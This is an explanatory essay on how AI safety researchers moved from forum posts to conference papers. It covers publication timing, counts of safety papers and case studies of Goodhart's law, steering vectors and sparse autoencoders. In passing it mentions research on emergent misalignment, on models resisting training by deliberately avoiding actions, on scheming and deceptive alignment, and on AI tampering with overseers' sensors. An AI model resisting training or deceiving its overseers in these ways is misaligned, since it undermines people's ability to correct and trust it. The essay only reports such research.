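Forum posts can include comparisons like these too. Nobody seems to have counted the baselines in a sample of posts and papers, so the evidence for a general change in form comes from individual cases.

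### Which comes first, the post or the paper?

On the MATS page, 12 posts from May 2023 onwards are set up as links to arXiv, but none from 2021 or 2022 are. Five of the 12 take a minute or two to read, about enough for an abstract and a link. The others take five to 11 minutes.

The dates of two well-known projects fit this pattern. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released a paper on sparse autoencoders on 15 September 2023 and the forum post six days later. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In February 2025, the paper on *emergent misalignment* came out one day before the post. The paper showed that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated situations.

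Forum comments are less useful when researchers post only after finishing the paper. A reader who spots a missing control can still prompt a new version, but the researchers have already spent their time and computing budget. If they had posted the plan or the first results, the same comment might have saved them weeks.

Many scholars still post early, though. Three posts appeared over nine months on whether a model can resist training by deliberately avoiding some actions. The first, in July 2025, raised the question; the second set out a conceptual framework; and the third reported on whether models could learn to do it. Other posts come after the paper and contain material that wouldn't fit in it. Bruce W. Lee published *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* five months after the paper named in its title.

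Researchers now use the forum to announce papers, but they still post drafts and afterthoughts there. For example, the post *SAE Probing: What is it good for?*, an 11-minute read on testing sparse autoencoders, appeared in November 2024, and a five-minute post of takeaways followed in March 2025. MATS lists a full paper on the same subject.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

The largest count of published papers covers every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026, which hasn't taken place yet. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read 55,794 titles and abstracts and sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

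| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The boundary between safety and its neighbouring classes is fuzzy. A model given only the abstract also can't distinguish authors taking up a new subject from authors starting to describe an old one as safety.

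Interpretability was the largest of 17 topics, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses (286). These four topics make up 73 percent of the total. Agent foundations had 27 papers, or about 1 percent.

In a second pass through the full text, the researchers looked for links to a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, and found them in about 600 papers. They credited each paper to the organisation that seemed to have led it. MATS had the most with 48, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The rules favoured MATS, because a fellowship could get credit from a line in the acknowledgements, while a company got credit only if its own authors led the paper. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind comes first with 107.

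In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the researchers could retrieve had one. Linked papers increased thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56 to 16 percent, so most of the growth came from people outside the safety community's institutions. The counts of linked papers are minimums, because the search could miss a mentor's name deep in an appendix.

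This count has no separate category for independent researchers. The 804 papers from 2026 without a link probably come mostly from universities, and the 48 from MATS are only 2 percent of all the safety papers.

#### Authors' choices and reviewers' choices

It is tempting to conclude from the figures of 657 and 27 that researchers prefer interpretability to agent foundations by 24 to 1. But the number of accepted papers depends on two things:

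accepted papers = submitted papers × acceptance rate

If reviewers accept 25 percent of papers on both topics, authors must have submitted about 2,630 papers on interpretability and 108 on agent foundations, a ratio of about 24 to 1. If reviewers accept only 5 percent of agent foundations papers, authors must have submitted 540 of them, and the ratio drops to about 5 to 1. The published count is consistent with either acceptance rate.

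ICLR publishes its rejected papers, so someone could run the same classifier on every submission. That would help measure the reviewers' part. It wouldn't show which papers authors never wrote because they expected rejection, which is the effect Byrnes had in mind.

The count also leaves out TMLR, workshops, preprints and forum posts, which are the routes newcomers use most. It can't distinguish a theorist who stopped writing from one who moved to the ILIAD proceedings. The gaps affect experimental work too. The classifier found only nine papers on *control* (limiting the damage a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm), although control is a common subject at MATS. Some of this work may be in workshops or on arXiv, and some may be counted under other topics, because each paper got only one.

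An earlier bibliography shows how much it can matter whether posts are counted. Its compilers counted 92 technical safety papers in 2019 and 82 in 2020, but when they included blog and forum posts, the total rose from 125 to 161. They warned that their collection of posts was haphazard and that a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper. Even so, a reader who saw only the paper counts could have mistaken a change of format for a loss of interest.

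### Do papers reward the wrong problems?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS, made a well-known version of this complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 LessWrong post. He argued that most researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives, and compared the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

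His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on something easier and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. This can happen without either of them being dishonest or caring about prestige.

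As a hypothetical example of how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. When their grants end, 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second have something to show, and funders renew only those grants. That leaves 10 people on the hard problems and 60 on the easy ones. After another round with the same odds, one person is left on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones.

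Wentworth added that people also avoid the hard parts of problems. Someone who starts on ELK may realize that a powerful AI could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, see no way to tackle this, and find a good excuse to go back to an easier version of the problem. He blamed this partly on recruitment through student clubs, and thought the field needed people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc.

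The selection argument is convincing, but it applies to tangible results in general, and Bob's could just as well be forum posts. Publication strengthens the effect only if reviewers and programmes demand a kind of result that the hard problems rarely produce. The main conferences' deadlines and page limits make that plausible. Wentworth also assumed that the popular problems are the wrong ones, though he acknowledged that under his own model they could be the right ones.

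Critics objected mainly to that assumption. In a later review of the post, one LessWrong user thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensibly prioritising tractable problems, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. Another reviewer found the post insightful but thought people could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem. An organiser of ILIAD, which Wentworth had praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly.

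*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, offers a more basic defence of experiments, arguing that almost all progress in deep learning has come from trying things, often with crude hacks, and that aligning these systems will probably work the same way. If that is right, a theorist who switches to experiments has moved closer to the central problem. The argument is weaker for dangers that appear only in systems more capable than those researchers can test.

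Papers can also help researchers correct each other by making specific claims that others can test, as happened with sparse autoencoders. After the 2023 paper made them popular, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether they helped detect concepts inside a model under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels. The autoencoders did not consistently beat simple methods. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso then found that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few features to be active at once, which makes them mix up related concepts. They also built a benchmark with known features so that others could check new designs.

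Some of the credit belongs to the forum, because MATS scholars published more than a dozen posts on sparse autoencoders in 2024 alone, including early criticism. Wentworth could also reply that this work is very thorough but addresses the questions that are easiest to study. Rigour makes a result more likely to be true, but researchers still have to judge whether the question matters.

### Other explanations

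Recent publishing rules probably didn't start the move toward experiments. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a third of that summer's final projects already involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. arXiv restricted position papers more than two years later, which may discourage conceptual work now. But MATS scholars already felt pressure to publish in 2023. At the end of that summer, three-quarters of them said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment.

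**Better models** probably explain a lot of the change. In August 2022 a MATS scholar posted *Externalized reasoning oversight*, which proposed making language models safer by having them reason in text that people can check. Few models reasoned at length before answering then, so there was little to test. By winter 2025 such models were common, and at least five of the 28 papers on MATS's list are about whether a model's written reasoning is honest or complete. Researchers with no interest in conferences would have wanted to run these experiments too. Safety's share of conference papers also rose from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 4.2 percent in 2024, soon after ChatGPT and powerful open models gave many more people something to study.

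Agent foundations research lost its main advocate, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which developed the agenda. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. This could have reduced the number of theoretical posts even if nobody had cared about papers.

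Mentors and employers also influence what newcomers write, since newcomers usually work on their mentor's agenda. For winter 2025, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows. MATS took about 40 mentors and 80 fellows, and deliberately reduced the share of interpretability in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. It based this decision on which research would be useful, and the decision changed what dozens of people wrote. For summer 2026, MATS planned to place 120 fellows with mentors or research groups, including Anthropic's Alignment Science team and the UK AI Security Institute. A fellow who hopes for a job with one of these teams has a good reason to run the experiments it cares about, even if they don't lead to a paper. Some of the other groups, such as the Alignment Research Center, also do theoretical work, so this doesn't push everyone in the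 same direction.

The effect of funders' preferences is harder to separate from the effect of publishing, because a funder may use papers to decide whom to support. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, is credited in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, is credited in 10. One grant-maker's preferences could therefore affect many independent researchers, who have few other sources of money. But funders' preferences can't explain most of the growth at conferences, since the great majority of the papers had no link to any safety funder.

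MATS also depends on donors, and its advertisement *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists the programme's paper count, citation count and h-index. A long argument posted on LessWrong doesn't add to the paper count and usually adds little to the other two. If donors judge MATS by these figures, it has a reason to prefer mentors whose scholars write papers, even if it never asks a scholar to change topic.

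## How is the work received once it is a paper?

Brauner expected papers to bring forum authors more readers and citations, and Krueger hoped they would also bring better-informed criticism. Some evidence comes from three ideas published as both forum posts and papers: a classification of the ways a measure can fail, a method for steering language models, and sparse autoencoders. All three became well known, so they show what a paper can add to a strong post but are a poor guide to what most authors should expect.

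### Goodhart's law

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, published *Goodhart Taxonomy* on LessWrong on 30 December 2017. Garrabrant proposed that measures break under pressure in four different ways: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional kind is the simplest. Suppose someone cares about a value *V* but can only see a score *U*, which also contains a random error *X*:

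*U* = *V* + *X*

Someone who picks the option with the highest score tends to pick a large error along with a high value. If the value *V* and the error *X* are independent and have the same distribution, each makes up half the score on average, so an option that scores 4 is worth about 2.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) appeared on arXiv about ten weeks after the forum post. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant said that it covered the four mechanisms in more detail. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint, so the roughly 57 citations that Manheim had counted by August 2022 were to a paper that had not been peer reviewed.

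Forum readers kept using the post after the paper came out. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Goodhart's law recommends the post as further reading and doesn't list the paper. One LessWrong reader found the post hard to use as a reference and tried writing a shorter version with other people's examples. In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critic of the post objected that the regressional kind is just the error that comes with any imperfect measure, and is therefore beside the point of the law. Manheim replied that the paper already included the caveats.

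### Steering vectors

The researchers who steered GPT-2-XL in May 2023 used only one pair of prompts at a time. A single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", can differ in ways unrelated to love or hate, and the method adds those differences to the model's activity too. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery et al., 2023) instead averaged the difference in the model's activity over many pairs of examples, where one example in each pair shows some behaviour and the other doesn't. The average keeps what the pairs have in common, while most of the accidental differences cancel out.

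The contrastive version went on arXiv on 9 December 2023 and appeared in August 2024 at ACL, the main NLP conference. ACL gave it an Outstanding Paper Award and a second award in the area of ethics, bias and fairness. The conference lists the paper as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), because its first author has published under two surnames. Alexander Turner worked on both this paper and the earlier one.

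An ACL award means more in this case than one from a general machine learning conference, because NLP researchers had accused the mechanistic interpretability community of ignoring their work. Two months after the conference, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that this community had started submitting to general conferences but still avoided specialist NLP tracks and venues. Nanda had conceded this on a panel at the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop. ACL's restrictions on preprints, since relaxed, had also discouraged submissions. The second award suggests that the steering paper went through the ethics area rather than the interpretability track, so it may not be much of an exception to this pattern.

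The current abstract of the earlier steering paper also credits NLP researchers, citing a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues for the term "steering vector". Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the general approach to 2013, when the word2vec method popularized representing words as lists of numbers and studying how those lists add and subtract.

### Sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the success story that independent researchers hope for. Its listed affiliations include MATS and EleutherAI, an open research group. The three joint first authors gave Gmail addresses, and a fourth author, Robert Huben, listed no institution. The paper appeared on arXiv in September 2023, as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop that December, and at ICLR in 2024.

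"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" reports that its features were easier to interpret than those from alternative methods, as measured by an automated test. It also reports that, in a task where a model has to work out which person in a sentence receives something, the features made it possible to locate the parts of the computation responsible for the answer more precisely than earlier methods had.

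It is hard to tell how much ICLR contributed to the paper's influence, because Anthropic researchers published a larger study of sparse autoencoders that same autumn. They posted it on the company's website without submitting it to a conference. They trained on 8 billion data points and split the activity of 512 neurons into up to 131,072 features. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's study with inspiring the flurry of follow-up work, though they cite both studies when they introduce the method.

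Anthropic didn't need a conference to get people's attention, but Cunningham and colleagues might have had a much harder time without one. Their timing was also excellent, since even a good paper on the same method might have found far fewer readers a year earlier.

Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full-time on this approach. It also lists several critiques, including one reporting that sparse autoencoders can "interpret" networks whose weights are still random and another reporting that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Some of the best evidence against the method is the unfavourable comparison with simple methods by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. That work came partly from MATS, which also helped produce the method and where Engels was a fellow.

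The result about random networks should have sounded familiar to NLP researchers. In 2018 and 2019, some had found that *probes*, small models trained to read information out of a larger one, could appear to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe use this finding to show why such methods need proper baselines, and say that many of the old criticisms also apply to sparse autoencoders. Someone who knew the earlier work would have had good reason to test random networks early.

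ICLR's reviewers had to judge whether the paper's experiments supported its claims, not whether the method would still look useful two years later, so accepting it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### What citation counts leave out

CitEc, an index of economics research, lists five citations for the Goodhart paper. This is less than a tenth of Manheim's total, mainly because CitEc covers a different literature. Few indexes cover forum posts, so a paper will almost always seem to have far more citations than the post it came from, even if people read and use the post more.

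Citations can also be confusing when two versions of a paper appear under different names. The arXiv version of the sparse autoencoder paper lists Cunningham first, but the conference version is cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). The contrastive steering paper likewise appears under both Panickssery and Rimsky. Unless an index merges the two versions, it will split their citations, and a reader may think they are separate papers.

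Totals for a whole programme can hide how unevenly citations are distributed. In September MATS reported about 220 papers, 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59. By definition, the papers outside the top 59 have at most 59 citations each. There are about 161 of these, so together they have at most

161 × 59 = 9,499 citations

The 220 papers have 19,000 citations, an average of about 86 each. The 59 most cited papers, just over a quarter of the total, must have at least half of those citations, so a newcomer's paper will probably receive fewer than the average.

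A citation also doesn't show what the citing researcher thought of the work. A paper that builds on sparse autoencoders and one that shows they don't help will both cite the 2023 paper, and each adds one to its count. Popular subjects attract more citations because more people write about them, so a theorem that only 12 people can use will never have a high count, even if all 12 rely on it.

### Accusations of rediscovery

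Publishing papers did bring the criticism that Krueger wanted, though it wasn't always polite. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some alignment researchers had advised against publishing because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the mechanistic interpretability community existed, and they started complaining once its papers reached academic venues.

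Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed one paper on controlling language models through their internal representations and called it important, but he said it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Another NLP researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov also invited the newcomers to submit to NLP venues, arguing that shared conferences would help the community grow even if people disagreed about methods.

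Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, had made a similar argument on the forum in early 2023. Casper had heard people in the safety community tell junior researchers to start projects and not spend much time reading. In an interpretability survey Casper co-wrote, only four of the 21 subsections drew heavily on the safety community's work, and only one covered *circuits*, the community's most popular approach.

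Casper and a commenter gave several examples of work that they thought had older equivalents. Other readers disputed them:

| Work in the safety community | Older work that critics pointed to | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition: networks pack many concepts into fewer neurons | Research on "entanglement", a term in use since 2012 | Two groups can study one problem under different names, and the older papers may not have run the same experiments |
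| Causal scrubbing: a way to test an explanation of a network | Causal abstraction, from 2020 onwards | The researchers knew the older work and thought theirs was importantly different, but forgot to cite it |
| Reverse-engineering small networks by hand | Program synthesis: writing programs automatically | The connection is far from obvious, and toy problems have often led to useful theories |
| Deceptive alignment: a model hides its aims | Trojans: hidden behaviour that an attacker plants | Deception is much fuzzier and may not produce obviously different behaviour |

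The most useful evidence about papers is an exchange about causal scrubbing. A commenter noticed that the forum post was missing a citation. The researcher who replied admitted the omission and hoped the team would correct it in the forthcoming arXiv paper.

Some readers thought Casper was exaggerating. One said it was a running joke in academia that somebody always complains about missing citations. Another argued that reinventing an idea can be productive, because people learn how to solve a problem by working through it themselves. Casper answered that the problem went beyond etiquette, since using different names had caused confusion and redundant work.

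Casper's complaint seems strongest where an older result would have changed an experiment. A missing citation for the word "superposition" is unfair to earlier researchers, but it does less damage than a missing baseline. Casper also acknowledged that the safety community's later work on superposition discussed earlier research much more thoroughly.

The two sides have since worked together. Casper, Nanda and researchers from Anthropic co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (TMLR, 2025) with Sharkey, Chughtai and others. Probing, which NLP researchers used long before the newcomers arrived, is now often considered a mechanistic method, according to *Unboxing the Black Box*.

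Papers may not be the main reason NLP researchers started calling their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to student interest, millions of dollars in available funding, and free pizza from student societies. An independent researcher with a good paper in a less fashionable area probably won't get the same welcome.

### How outsiders judge the community

Some academics object to the forum's community as well as to missing references. Saphra told Transformer that many academics used to be as suspicious of alignment as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger wrote that some claims on LessWrong make established researchers think its users are confident because they know so little. In a paper, an author can present a result without asking readers to accept anything else people say on the forum. One person who replied to Brauner gave this as a reason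 to use arXiv, since linking to LessWrong shows readers that you associate with "a somewhat weird group".

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. In their view, the community's forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions reinforce each other and spread its ideas through companies, universities and governments.

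If Ahmed and colleagues are right, turning a post into a paper may spread its assumptions to more people without exposing them to independent scrutiny, especially if the reviewers come from the same community. Transformer describes a related criticism of papers on "scheming", in which AI models secretly pursue their own aims. The critics pointed out that a small, close-knit group had written most of these papers, and compared them to the flawed studies of ape language 50 years ago. Publishing the results as papers hadn't settled the critics' doubts.

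Readers can't judge whether a particular result is correct from the culture of the community that produced it. People who share every assumption about existential risk can still run a sound experiment, and outsiders can repeat it. Criticism of that culture is more worrying for claims that depend on interpretation, such as whether a model "intended" to deceive someone.

A LessWrong post linking to Ahmed and colleagues' paper got three comments, none of them about the argument. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't tell what the main point was.

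One machine learning researcher, replying to Krueger, found LessWrong research even harder to understand than academic articles, and had heard the same from colleagues. Another commenter had shown forum posts to people in machine learning. Some assumed that an author they had never heard of must be unknown for a reason. Others said there was too little code or mathematics to judge the work: "I can't even say it is wrong." These are anecdotes from people who already favoured papers, but they suggest that turning a post into a paper should make its claim clearer, not just put it in LaTeX.

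### What gets lost between the post and the paper

A finished paper may get less forum discussion than a rough post, since suggesting changes seems less useful by then. The examples here don't settle this. Casper's full-length post started a long debate that included people whose work it criticised. The link to Ahmed and colleagues' paper got almost no response, but the person who posted it hadn't written the paper and couldn't defend it. A fairer comparison would count comments on full posts and on links to papers by the same authors, and separate technical comments from congratulations.

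The forum announcement of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* led to a useful exchange. A reader asked about one of the baselines, an older way of separating mixed signals called independent component analysis (ICA). A co-author explained that the team hadn't found a version of ICA that worked on graphics processors, so they had used slower software and much less data. ICA got about a million examples, between a tenth and a fiftieth of what the autoencoders got. The co-author wasn't sure that more data would help, but said that a better version might beat the baseline in the paper, and invited someone to build one.

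The paper's abstract says only that the features were more interpretable than those from alternative approaches. Someone deciding whether to use ICA would learn more from the comment. It describes a practical problem of the kind that researchers mention in conversation but that often seems too minor for a paper.

Conversion doesn't always remove caveats, though. Manheim thought the Goodhart paper had the qualifications that critics wanted from the post, and the grokking paper kept its speculation in an appendix. Failures can also become papers when they are the main result, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed. Small failures along the way, such as a setting that didn't work or a week lost to bad software, are the most likely to be left out. Authors can keep them by linking to a forum post that describes them.

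Readers may also miss improvements because they open an outdated version. According to arXiv, Cunningham's team last updated the sparse autoencoder preprint on 4 October 2023, months before ICLR published the paper, so anyone who reads it there won't see changes that the reviewers prompted later. The contrastive steering team uploaded a new version in July 2024, a month before ACL, so its preprint is more likely to match the published paper.

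### Does a paper still signal quality in 2026?

AI tools have made it much cheaper to produce something that looks like a paper, so a preprint's format now says very little about the work behind it. Peer review still adds information, but less reliably than before. Suppose, as a made-up example, that reviewers accept 50 percent of sound papers and 10 percent of unsound ones:

| | Sound papers submitted | Unsound papers submitted | Accepted papers that are sound |
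|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap AI writing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 of 600 (83%) |
| After it | 1,000 | 4,000 | 500 of 900 (56%) |

The reviewers are just as good in the second row, but acceptance is much weaker evidence that a paper is sound because they have more bad papers to catch. Accepted papers are still more likely to be sound than submissions overall, of which only 20 percent were. If the extra papers also rush reviewers, or lead more of them to hand the job to a chatbot, the evidence gets weaker still. AI could also help authors and reviewers find mistakes, so the real figure could move in either direction.

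Researchers in the field already rely on other signals. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. This gives them less reason to publish at NeurIPS or ICML if their reputation depends on "how many Twitter likes you get". But likes are even easier to get than papers, and they favour people who already have followers.

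Personal contacts also matter a lot. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone familiar than to vet "a random person from the internet". A reviewed paper helps an applicant with no contacts more than one who has them, even if it is a weaker signal than it was five years ago.

Evidence that is harder to fake helps a paper. For an experiment, this could be code that a stranger can run or another team's replication. TMLR and ICLR publish their reviews, so a careful employer can see which objections the author answered. An award such as ACL's is more informative than acceptance alone, because the conference chose that paper over hundreds of other accepted papers. Most newcomers won't win an award, but they can all publish their code.
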